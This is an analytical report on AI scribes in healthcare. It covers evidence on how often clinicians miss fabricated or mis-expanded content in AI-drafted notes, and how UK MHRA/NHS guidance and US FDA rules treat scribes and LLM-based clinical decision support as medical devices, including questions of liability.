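Clinicians who use scribes have little time to read the notes carefully. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a primary care simulation, found that clinicians spent 36.3% of an encounter on documentation by hand and 11.2% with a scribe. In a ten-minute consultation, 11.2% is just over a minute. A GP reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute needs about 100 seconds to read a 400-word note, plus time to compare it with her memory and correct it. NHS England promises savings of up to two or three minutes per consultation in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face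 care* (2026), and any extra checking reduces those savings.

Scribes can also produce more text to check. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which notes grew longer while the time spent on them fell slightly. In the emergency department with few scribe users, however, AI-assisted notes were shorter.

A clinician's memory of a consultation is probably best straight afterwards and gets worse as the clinic goes on. A GP who signs 25 notes at the end of the day has to recall which of several patients with chest pain denied pain in the arm. The Wisconsin researchers recorded how often practitioners closed a note before seeing the next patient and how often they closed it the same day, but neither measure shows whether clinicians miss more errors when they sign late.

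Some fabrications may be hard to catch even when the consultation is fresh in the clinician's memory. A GP who nearly always asks whether chest pain spreads may well read "no radiation to arm or jaw" and believe that she asked this time too, even if she didn't. Typing the note herself would force her to go back over the consultation, and a scribe removes that step. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* raises a related worry, that clinicians who stop writing notes may lose chances to develop their clinical reasoning.

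### Which errors clinicians notice

The discharge trial offers the most direct evidence on this point. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either documents that staff assembled from templates, as usual, or documents that a language model drafted and a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group.

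The model made 22 additions that the chart did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians caught only six (27%). The usual formula for small samples gives plausible ranges of about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the formula assumes the errors are independent.

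A wrongly expanded abbreviation is closer to a mishearing than to an invention, because it starts from something in the chart. "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or for multiple sclerosis. Readers who know that the chart said "MS" see an expansion that fits what they remember and move on. An invented referral stands out because it matches nothing they remember. If this explanation is right, the fabrications most likely to survive review are those that resemble something true, such as "no radiation to arm or jaw".

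Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output. People may overlook an error because the software has usually been right, or trust the software over their own knowledge. The discharge trial is consistent with automation bias but can't separate it from fatigue, because tired people also miss errors in text that a colleague wrote. A cleaner experiment would plant the same errors in drafts labeled as written by either a colleague or software, then compare how many errors reviewers miss under each label.

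Reassuringly, researchers also found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the trial's 117 final records. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so a true rate of up to about 5% among them would still be compatible with finding none. Clinicians in the trial could also check the drafts against the chart they were based on, whereas a GP using a scribe often has only her memory of the consultation.

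Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study, by Bergman and colleagues, of 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. Some of the difference may be false alarms, since the vendor deliberately chose two methods that differed in sensitivity. But if even a third of the extra flags were right, clinicians would have missed about as many faulty notes as they found.

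Editing can also make a draft worse. In a South Korean study covered by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 cases. Independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5), presumably because the editors had cut material that the raters thought useful.

Clinicians do catch some errors when they review scribe notes before signing them. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 32% of scribe users said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses comments that American clinicians sent from inside the scribe app. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions accounted for 18.5% of the safety-related comments, and some clinicians reported notes that listed conditions their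 patients did not have.

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of their drafts. If review removed 82% of these, about 2% of signed notes would still contain a hallucination, and a GP who signs 15 scribed notes a day would sign a flawed one roughly every three working days. At the 27% catch rate for abbreviations, the GP would sign more than one a day. These estimates are rough and only illustrative, because the hallucination rate and the catch rates come from different kinds of document.

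### Errors that get past review

A clinician who spots an error still has to fix it before anyone relies on the note. If the GP files the chest pain draft immediately and plans to correct it that evening, the person reading that afternoon's ECG may already have seen the erroneous "relieved by GTN spray".

Errors in letters can spread further than errors in notes because letters are sent outside the clinic. Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts from members of the public and heard several times from patients who had noticed errors that a professional had missed. One of these patients, who works in healthcare, recognised a misdiagnosis in their own summary. Stanciuc describes a case in which a scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

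People who had noticed a problem were more likely to respond, so these accounts can't show how common such errors are. They do show that fabrications get through review in ordinary NHS care and that patients sometimes find them. Most patients would struggle to do this. They know whether they take Prozac, but few would question a missing "null" before "demyelination".

### Comparison with notes people write themselves

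Doctors' own notes are far from perfect, and a scribe should be compared with the methods it replaces. Before the Wisconsin trial, 83% of the practitioners typed their notes, 85% used templates and 59% used the dictation software Fluency Direct. Dictation software mistranscribes drug names much as a scribe does. A template pre-filled with a normal examination can record findings that nobody made, so notes can contain fabrications even when no AI is involved.

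One in four adults in England say they have spotted an error in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. People, rather than AI, presumably wrote most of those entries.

Direct comparisons between AI-assisted and human notes give mixed results.

| Source | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JUCM | Emergency discharge notes: AI drafts edited by physicians, or notes by hand | AI-assisted notes more correct, 4.38 against 4.20 out of 5 |
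| Afshar and Baumann | Match between the note and the billing diagnosis, in 6,110 notes | AI notes better, 6.87 against 5.94 out of 10 |
| GOSH DRIVE | Notes and letters from real clinics, without and with a scribe | No consistent difference |
| *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* | AI scribe or human scribe in one emergency department | Similar for adults, worse with AI for children |

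In the South Korean study, physicians wrote each note by hand first and edited the AI draft after a one-hour break, so they already knew the case the second time. This may have made the AI-assisted notes look better than they otherwise would have. The Wisconsin figure is about billing codes, and a note can support its code even if it contains an invented symptom.

Palm and colleagues counted fewer hallucinations in notes written by people, and human-written notes also received higher quality ratings in the Veterans Health Administration's comparison. Quality scores are shaky evidence, though. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes, on a scale similar to the one used for the veterans' notes, had a correlation of only 0.07, little better than chance.

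British GPs who use scribes are more positive, with 55% rating the output better than their standard notes. They may be right about clarity and detail, which a reader can see on the page, but accuracy is harder to judge that way. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. To find out, researchers would have to record consultations with and without a scribe, let clinicians sign their notes as they normally do, and check both sets of signed notes against the recordings.

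## Why the UK treats most scribes as outside device law

In June 2025, NHS England told hospitals and GP practices that any scribe that summarised consultations had to be a registered medical device. In July 2026, the MHRA said that a scribe that only drafts summaries for a clinician to review is not a device. Both positions interpret the same law, the 2002 Regulations, but the newer one assumes that a clinician will check every draft.

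### How the position changed

NHS England issued its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. Under the guidance, a transcription tool is a medical device if it produces summaries that clinicians use for a medical purpose, according to *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, Sinclair McAusland's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

A stricter rule followed in June. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote to tell NHS technology leaders that every scribe that generates summaries needed at least class I status, as Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* reports. He complained that clinicians were widely using products that did not comply, some of them on free trials. According to Tech Monitor, NHS England told healthcare providers to stop using such products.

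Under the second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, device status depended on a product's intended purpose and its "level of functionality". A tool that only transcribed had low functionality, because a qualified user could easily verify the text. Summarising with generative AI counted as high functionality and would probably make the product a device. Drafting letters or generating codes that inform clinical decisions could do the same, as could anything that made the output harder to verify. MHRA helped NHS England write this part of the guidance.

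In October 2025 NHS England announced a national registry of scribe suppliers. The *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) required each supplier to hold class I status and a current assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's standard checks on digital products.

Class I status was a modest safeguard, because nobody outside the company had to test the scribe for fabrication. But it gave the supplier a device manufacturer's legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the MHRA.

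Ministers, meanwhile, wanted faster adoption. In September 2025, the government launched a national commission on AI regulation and asked it to look at speeding up access to note-taking assistants. The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* said "regulatory uncertainty" was holding these assistants back.

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA published guidance and NHS England revised its own. Suppliers on the registry now need MHRA registration only where it applies, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird.

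### MHRA's argument

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) starts from the rule that a product's intended purpose decides whether it is a device, whatever technology it uses. MHRA argues that documenting a consultation is not a medical purpose, even if the document is useful to the next doctor. It compares scribes to software that displays a medical text, which may help a doctor reach a diagnosis but does not itself diagnose, and to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts, which only documents the meeting.

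The rest of the argument is that the clinician receives a draft to review and correct, and that the manufacturer does not intend the scribe to supply anything "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". Clinical decisions therefore still rest on the clinician's own knowledge, so the scribe is not a device.

The comparison with a medical text is weak because a digital copy has the same words as the original, whereas a summary leaves out most of a consultation and rephrases the rest. The comparison with a meeting is closer, since a meeting summary can also omit or invent things.

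The legal definition of a device doesn't mention clinician review. Review matters only as evidence of what the manufacturer intends, because a company that tells doctors to check every draft doesn't intend them to rely on the draft alone. A scribe's legal status would therefore be the same however many fabrications doctors missed.

### The nine examples

MHRA illustrates its argument with nine invented products.

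| Example | What the product does | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No |
| 3 | Sorts what was said into problem lists, medication lists or order sets for a clinician to confirm | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that someone said aloud | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
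| 6 | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as example 2, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| 8 | Files the transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation or conversation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

The scribes in examples 2 and 7 have the same functions and would presumably fabricate at the same rate. The scribe in example 7 is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". If the manufacturer dropped that claim from all its material, the scribe would stop being a device.

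This follows from a law that defines a device by what its manufacturer says it is for, although the result may seem arbitrary. Under the same law, a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't help a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, even in a sales presentation. The manufacturer in example 6 tries to rely on disclaimers. It denies offering clinical suggestions and warns that its "insights" feature doesn't replace ordinary diagnosis, but it promotes that feature to customers.

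Examples 5 and 9 both draw on the patient's record. For the man with chest pain, a letter that lists his ramipril and his blood pressure of 152/90 would fit example 5, because it only presents existing information. If the software also analysed his ECG report and added "findings suggest angina", it would fit example 9. MHRA notes that the product in example 9 shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on its answer. Showing the reasoning might not keep such a product out of device law, since MHRA treats the insights in example 6 as medical without discussing reasoning.

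Example 4 covers a scribe that suggests the code for angina after the GP says "angina". If the patient describes chest tightness on the stairs but the GP names no diagnosis, a scribe that suggests the same code is deducing a diagnosis, which MHRA excludes from the example. The vendor researchers wanted scribes to be free to write any diagnosis a trained clinician would reasonably draw, but that feature could make a scribe a device.

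The list omits a scribe that files its notes unreviewed but orders nothing, even though such a product would put every fabrication straight into the record. A clinician reviews the output of all five non-devices, while the product in example 8 both skips review and orders tests.

Scribes can also change category after a hospital has bought them. MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider device status with every change to the product. NHS England and MHRA predict in a joint letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that scribes will come to support ordering medicines and diagnostic tests. Such a product could stay outside device law if a clinician confirmed each order and the software made no recommendations of its own.

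### When a scribe falls into class IIa

For scribes that are devices, MHRA considers two of Britain's classification rules most relevant.

Software counts as an active device. Rule 10 puts an active device intended for diagnosis in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital physiological processes, and in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts active devices that no other rule covers in class I.

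"Direct diagnosis" covers software that names the disease by itself, software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, and software whose manufacturer claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. MHRA gives the example of a scribe that analyses a consultation and estimates the probability that the patient has a disease. If the manufacturer intends clinicians to rely on that figure in choosing treatment, the scribe is in class IIa and needs outside certification. For software that patients use themselves, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis.

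MHRA does not assign classes to its nine examples. The claim in example 7 that the scribe "guides diagnosis" seems to meet the third test. If it does, one advertising claim could move a product from outside device law into class IIa. A scribe that suggested only follow-up appointments might instead be a class I device, which its manufacturer could assess without outside review.

### A diagnosis nobody made

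Suppose the GP names no diagnosis, but the scribe's draft note reads "Impression: stable angina". If the manufacturer built a feature to suggest diagnoses, the scribe is a device, probably in class IIa. If the model made the diagnosis up, the scribe can stay outside device law, because the MHRA says that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". The hospital doctor who opens the note next week reads the same diagnosis in both cases, but only the scribe built to suggest diagnoses would have needed examination by an outside body.

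This rule is sensible because otherwise any error could create a medical purpose. Dictation software that typed "angina" when the doctor said "no angina" would become a diagnostic device, and hardly any software used in a clinic could avoid regulation. But inventing a diagnosis is a more predictable fault than a slip of that kind. Four of the seven commercial scribes tested on acted consultations invented a diagnosis, so a manufacturer can expect, before selling a scribe, that it will sometimes do so.

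The word "inherently" leaves MHRA some room to treat a scribe that adds diagnoses as a device. MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from how the products are presented. A company that knew its scribe often added diagnoses, and left them in because customers liked them, would struggle to argue that they were unintended. MHRA has not said how often a scribe can add diagnoses before it counts as a device.

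The MHRA calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour" of generative AI and wants manufacturers to reduce the risk first through design, then through other protective measures, and last through warnings. For a scribe, a design measure might be to leave the "Impression" heading blank unless the GP has stated a diagnosis. A banner reminding the GP to check the draft is a warning, so it would come last.

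This advice has little force for an excluded scribe, because MHRA's guidance is generally not binding and its stated scope excludes how to handle non-device products. The advice is also in some tension with the case for exclusion, because clinician review, much like a warning, leaves the error in the draft for a busy person to find.

### The Royal College of Physicians' objections

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, criticised the decision soon after MHRA announced it. Its argument starts from the premise that generative scribes interpret and prioritise information and select what goes into the note, which is why it calls them "inference machines". The error studies support this premise, since omissions far outnumber inventions and are often failures of selection.

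The College then argues that this selection affects care. If a summary informs diagnosis, treatment or coding, the College finds it hard to deny that the software is providing decision support "in all but name". MHRA's position, as the College reports it, is that classification depends on what the software is for. Both can be right, because a note that omits a father's heart attack may well change what the next doctor does, even if the manufacturer only meant to save typing. The law classifies software by its intended purpose rather than its effects, so the College is partly objecting to the law itself. MHRA did have some choice in how to read that law, though, as the earlier guidance shows.

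Another objection is that companies could sell similar products under different rules depending on how they market them. MHRA acknowledges this in example 7. The same is true of other devices, but it matters more for generative software because one model can do many jobs and a company can change its claims faster than its product.

The College concludes from this that oversight will weaken and that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for errors. NHS England and MHRA do not dispute the second point. In their joint letter, they tell NHS leaders that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe generates before relying on it for patient care. They also ask boards to ensure that staff receive training and that their organisations consider automation bias, which is one reason review may miss some errors.

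Dr Anne Kinderlerer, the College's digital health lead, predicts that light regulation now could lead to harsher rules later if patient safety incidents destroy confidence in the technology. That is plausible but hard to test in advance. She also worries that the NHS will end up with tools that cannot work together. This seems less closely tied to device status, because the joint letter tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to their record systems whether or not the scribe is a device.

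The technology trade association techUK defends MHRA. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), it calls class I status for scribes "a cautionary, interim position" and says that most scribes on the market are administrative tools. It also objects to a framework that puts identical requirements on a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm. But the NHS had not done that, because it required only class I status of scribes, while software that diagnoses disease from scans would normally need outside certification.

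techUK also points out that NHS bodies can still insist on device status when they buy a scribe. This is a less useful safeguard than it sounds. A product with no medical purpose is not a device, so a supplier that wanted to meet the condition would presumably have to claim a medical purpose or add a medical function.

### What still applies to an excluded scribe

Two NHS clinical safety standards apply in England to digital products whether or not they are devices. Under DCB0129, the supplier must verify that its product is safe and write a clinical safety case. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice that uses the product prepares its own safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. A hazard log for a scribe might list "note records an allergy nobody mentioned", the harm this could cause and the measures that reduce the risk. Many organisations will probably name clinician review as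 the main measure.

Small practices may find it difficult to provide a suitably trained clinical safety officer to oversee each deployment. SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, calls it unrealistic for every practice to appoint one. Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. The committees recommend that integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, fund a GP to do the job for several practices. If a board can't help, the practice is still responsible.

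Data protection law also applies, and an organisation must assess the privacy risks before using a scribe. In April 2026 NHS England published further advice with input from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), clinicians don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in that patient's own care, but transparency is essential. The second version of NHS England's guidance recommends telling patients beforehand what the scribe will record and who will use the output, so that they can object.

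Under the terms in that version, the supplier registry also requires suppliers to show evidence of real-world benefit in the NHS, report on their product's performance and add safeguards that keep generated content within its intended use. The safeguard requirement comes closest to a rule against invented diagnoses. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any of the products.

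The earlier registry terms also required postmarket surveillance (collecting and reviewing safety evidence once a product is in use) "in accordance with Class 1 Registration". An excluded scribe has no such registration, so its manufacturer no longer has this duty under device law. Hospitals can partly replace it through their contracts. NHS England and MHRA advise them to secure rights to monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

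NHS England's guidance covers only England, whereas MHRA's exclusion applies in Scotland and Wales too.

### Who is liable for a fabrication

NHS England warned in its June 2025 letter that the local trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a scribe that did not comply with NHS standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

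Liability is less clear when the scribe does comply. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted", with few court decisions to go on. A trust or practice owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which means it stays responsible even if it leaves part of the work to someone else. If nobody can show the supplier is liable, or the supplier is underinsured, the claim may fall on the trust or practice.

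If a doctor relies on the invented "relieved by GTN spray" and the man with chest pain comes to harm, he would probably claim against the practice or hospital, which might then try to recover the money from the scribe's supplier. NHS England advises organisations to settle responsibilities in the contract and to take legal advice before they buy. It also warns that writing their own templates may affect how liability is divided.

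### The national commission and the planned reforms

The current position may not last. MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, and the commission reported a year later. More than 12,000 people contributed evidence, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They broadly supported AI in healthcare but wanted strong safety standards and meaningful human oversight, and they wanted to know when clinicians were using it.

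Some of the commission's findings are in tension with the July guidance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's concern that many manufacturers self-declare their AI products as class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. Six weeks earlier, MHRA had said that scribes that only summarise did not need even self-registration. The commission also wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device, which could confirm or reverse the exclusion of scribes.

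Other recommendations by the commission are aimed mainly at medical devices, so they would do little for scribes while scribes stay outside device law. They include staged authorisation, in which the NHS would first use a new AI model under close supervision. The commission also proposes continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

The commission's proposals on responsibility could apply more widely because they rely on contracts, which can cover a product whether or not it is a device. The commission wants these contracts to set out what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each do to control risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This concern is close to the Royal College's complaint about scribes.

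The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that MHRA also opened a new phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory approaches. But accepting the recommendations does not amend the 2002 Regulations. Until ministers change the definition of a device or MHRA revises its guidance, a company can sell a scribe without registering it as a device if the scribe only summarises.

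## Which clinical software US law leaves outside FDA review

MHRA uses guidance, which it can rewrite, to keep scribes that summarise outside device law, whereas the US Congress put its exclusions in statute. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA can't make the developers of that software test it for fabrication before sale, and it needs special grounds to override an exclusion.

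### The exclusions in section 520(o)

The exclusions apply to functions, so a single product can have both device and non-device functions. The table follows the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*.

| Excluded function | What it covers | Main limit | Can FDA reclaim it by order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Billing, appointments, admissions, business analytics | Must support the running of a healthcare facility | No |
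| General wellness | Encouraging a healthy lifestyle | Must be unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease | No |
| Electronic patient records | Storing, transferring or displaying the equivalent of a paper chart | Must be part of certified software and must not interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment | Yes |
| Test results and device data | Storing, transferring or displaying results, with general background | Must not interpret the results | Yes |
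| Decision support for professionals | Recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Must meet four conditions | Yes |

To bring an excluded software function back under review, FDA must find that use of the function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must then publish its evidence, take comments for at least 30 days and issue a final order. Separately, FDA keeps its authority over any software risky enough to meet the criteria for class III.

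Congress also addressed products that combine excluded functions with device functions. If a scribe has an excluded note-writing function and a diagnostic function that is a device, FDA cannot regulate the note-writing as a device, but it can consider how the notes affect the diagnostic function. A reviewer could therefore ask what happens to a suggested diagnosis when the note it is based on contains the invented phrase "relieved by GTN spray".

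### The four conditions for decision support

The decision support exclusion matters most for generative software, because it can cover a program that recommends a diagnosis. The function has to meet all four conditions:

1. It must not be "intended to acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". The same goes for a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood) and for "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", such as an ECG machine.
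2. Its purpose must be "displaying, analyzing, or printing medical information about a patient or other medical information". Peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines are among the statute's examples.
3. It must support or provide "recommendations to a health care professional" on the "prevention, diagnosis, or treatment of a disease or condition".
4. It must enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the manufacturer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

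FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but a continuous stream of glucose readings as a pattern. Software can therefore use the 152/90 in the chest pain note and stay outside device law if it meets the other conditions, but software that analyses the man's ECG waveform is a device.

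### Can a language model show the basis for its advice?

The fourth condition will be the hardest for an LLM to meet. FDA's guidance recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also tell the clinician about missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods if those methods let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model can describe its own validation but may not know what data the model was trained on.

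Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at FDA, answered a question about LLMs at the agency's March 2026 town hall, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Deoras said an LLM function may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. This confirms that FDA does not rule LLMs out but otherwise mostly restates the condition.

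Suppose the scribe adds "Consider urgent referral for suspected angina" to the chest pain note and lists three reasons: tightness on exertion, relief from GTN spray, and a named guideline that recommends referral. The GP will recognise the tightness from the consultation. The scribe made up the relief from the spray, and the GP has to remember that nobody mentioned a spray to notice the error. The guideline may not exist, or it may exist but recommend something else, which would take longer to discover.

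Users can't review the basis for a recommendation if it relies on an invented guideline, and FDA's examples support this. The agency treats a tool that ranks depression treatments from clinical studies as a device, partly because users can't get the full study reports. A similar tool for chemotherapy drugs can meet the review condition because it identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each study. A fabricated study has no full report to identify. Invented sources may also breach the second condition. Deoras said that a tool fails it if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources.

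The model generates its stated reasons in the same way as its recommendation, so they may justify the advice without describing what produced it. How much this matters depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical case for the recommendation, a doctor can judge that case on its merits, provided the facts and sources are real, but if it means whatever drove the output, the model's account is weak evidence. FDA's guidance partly supports both readings. It asks for guidelines and studies, but it also classes a mammogram follow-up tool as a device partly because the doctor can't see which key variables influenced its recommendations.

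A sensible test would count a reason the software gives only if the clinician can check it against something the model did not write. A developer could meet this test by copying passages word for word from a fixed library of guidelines and linking each fact about the patient to a line in the transcript. This would largely prevent invented references, though the model could still apply a real guideline to the wrong patient. FDA has not adopted such a test. An occasional false citation probably would not turn a product into a device, because the statute depends on what the manufacturer intends.

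The condition also requires only that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, and a clinician short of time may not do so. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on what kind. A good test would involve planting false citations and counting how many clinicians catch them. Developers can ask FDA whether their software qualifies for the exclusion, but they generally decide for themselves, so many products may never be tested this way.

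### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA revised its decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four conditions did not change, because only Congress can change them.

The main change concerns software that gives one specific recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software failed the third condition, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. FDA still reads the condition that way, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements against the software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

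These products are still legally devices. FDA calls its approach enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA can withdraw it. They also write that FDA deleted a statement that any risk score for a specific disease fails the third condition, and that the agency now seems to expect less detailed disclosure about algorithms.

FDA still oversees software that supports urgent decisions, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The cardiovascular tool would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

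On the same day, FDA revised its separate wellness policy, *General Wellness* (2026). The change mainly helps makers of wearables. FDA had earlier sent the company WHOOP a warning letter, arguing that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing disease. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without FDA review if the maker offers it only for wellness. The maker must not present it as a substitute for an authorised device or use it to guide clinical action, and must validate any values that mimic clinical ones. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the policy does not specifically address AI products.

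### Supporters and critics

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Some critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that FDA was adding conditions Congress never wrote. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington welcomed several clarifications but saw no fundamental deregulation.

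Goodman and Morgan (2026), two University of Maryland researchers, thought the change was much bigger. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, they argue that many generative tools that probably needed FDA sign-off before could now reach clinics without it. They are especially worried about the handover from software to doctor. An AI scribe might soon suggest a diagnosis based on a conversation the doctor doesn't closely remember, and it isn't clear how much information the scribe should give the doctor.

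Covington is right about the law, since a tool that gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses could already avoid FDA review under the 2022 guidance. But chatbots readily give a single answer, so the new policy may matter more for LLM products than for older software. FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". A KevinMD commentary, *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), warns that this leaves developers to decide when a single recommendation is justified, under commercial pressure to interpret the term broadly.

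Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, is more positive about adoption. In *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, Ranji expects wider use of generative AI for diagnosis, but also warns of automation bias and of clinicians losing skills. Gonzalez and Newberger thought FDA had at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but even they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment.

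The guidance contains very little about AI. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one method that a developer might describe to users, but does not explain how a generative product could meet the conditions.

### A scribe that summarises

A scribe that only drafts a note for the doctor to review almost certainly needs no FDA authorisation, much as in the UK, but the legal reason is less certain. If the vendor claims no role in diagnosis or treatment, the scribe may not meet the basic definition of a device, in which case it would not need an exclusion.

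According to Covington, FDA has also signalled that some software that helps with clinical documentation counts as administrative support. The statute's list of administrative tasks includes billing and scheduling but not clinical notes, although the list is not exhaustive. The exclusion for patient records fits AI scribes less well, because a scribe composes a new document instead of storing or displaying an existing one, and a stand-alone scribe may not be part of certified software. The decision support exclusion might also apply, because FDA counts patient summaries such as discharge papers among the outputs that satisfy the exclusion's third condition.

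If fabricated notes began to harm patients, FDA could issue an order to bring scribes that rely on the decision support exclusion under device regulation, but it has no such power over scribes excluded as administrative software.

A scribe could also become a device by analysing how a patient sounds. At the town hall, FDA said that software using voice characteristics to make recommendations about mental illness would likely fail the first two conditions. A scribe can write down "I've been feeling low", but it would probably be a device if it inferred depression from the patient's tone of voice.

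### A scribe that suggests a diagnosis

In the US, an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses can stay outside device law if it advises a health professional, works from text and shows the basis for its suggestions. In Britain, a feature built to suggest diagnoses makes the scribe a medical device.

For a man with chest pain, the safest way for a scribe to stay outside FDA review would be to list several possible diagnoses, such as angina, acid reflux and a strained muscle, with the evidence for each. If the scribe suggested only angina, its developer would have to rely on FDA's enforcement discretion. FDA's guidance extends that discretion to software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which is doubtful for acid reflux or a strained muscle.

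Urgency could also affect whether software falls under FDA review. FDA says that software which uses ECG reports and blood results to identify a possible heart attack is a device, because it supports time-critical decisions. A scribe that suggests routine follow-up for two weeks of chest tightness might therefore fall outside review, while one that warns of a heart attack in progress would not. One LLM can easily do both, and its developer may struggle to limit it to suggestions that don't require review.

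FDA has not said how it would treat an AI scribe that invents a diagnosis but has no feature for suggesting diagnoses. The manufacturer would presumably argue, as MHRA does, that an error does not create a new intended purpose.

### A chatbot that advises patients

The decision support exclusion covers only advice to professionals. FDA states that software which gives such advice to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and cites as one example an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

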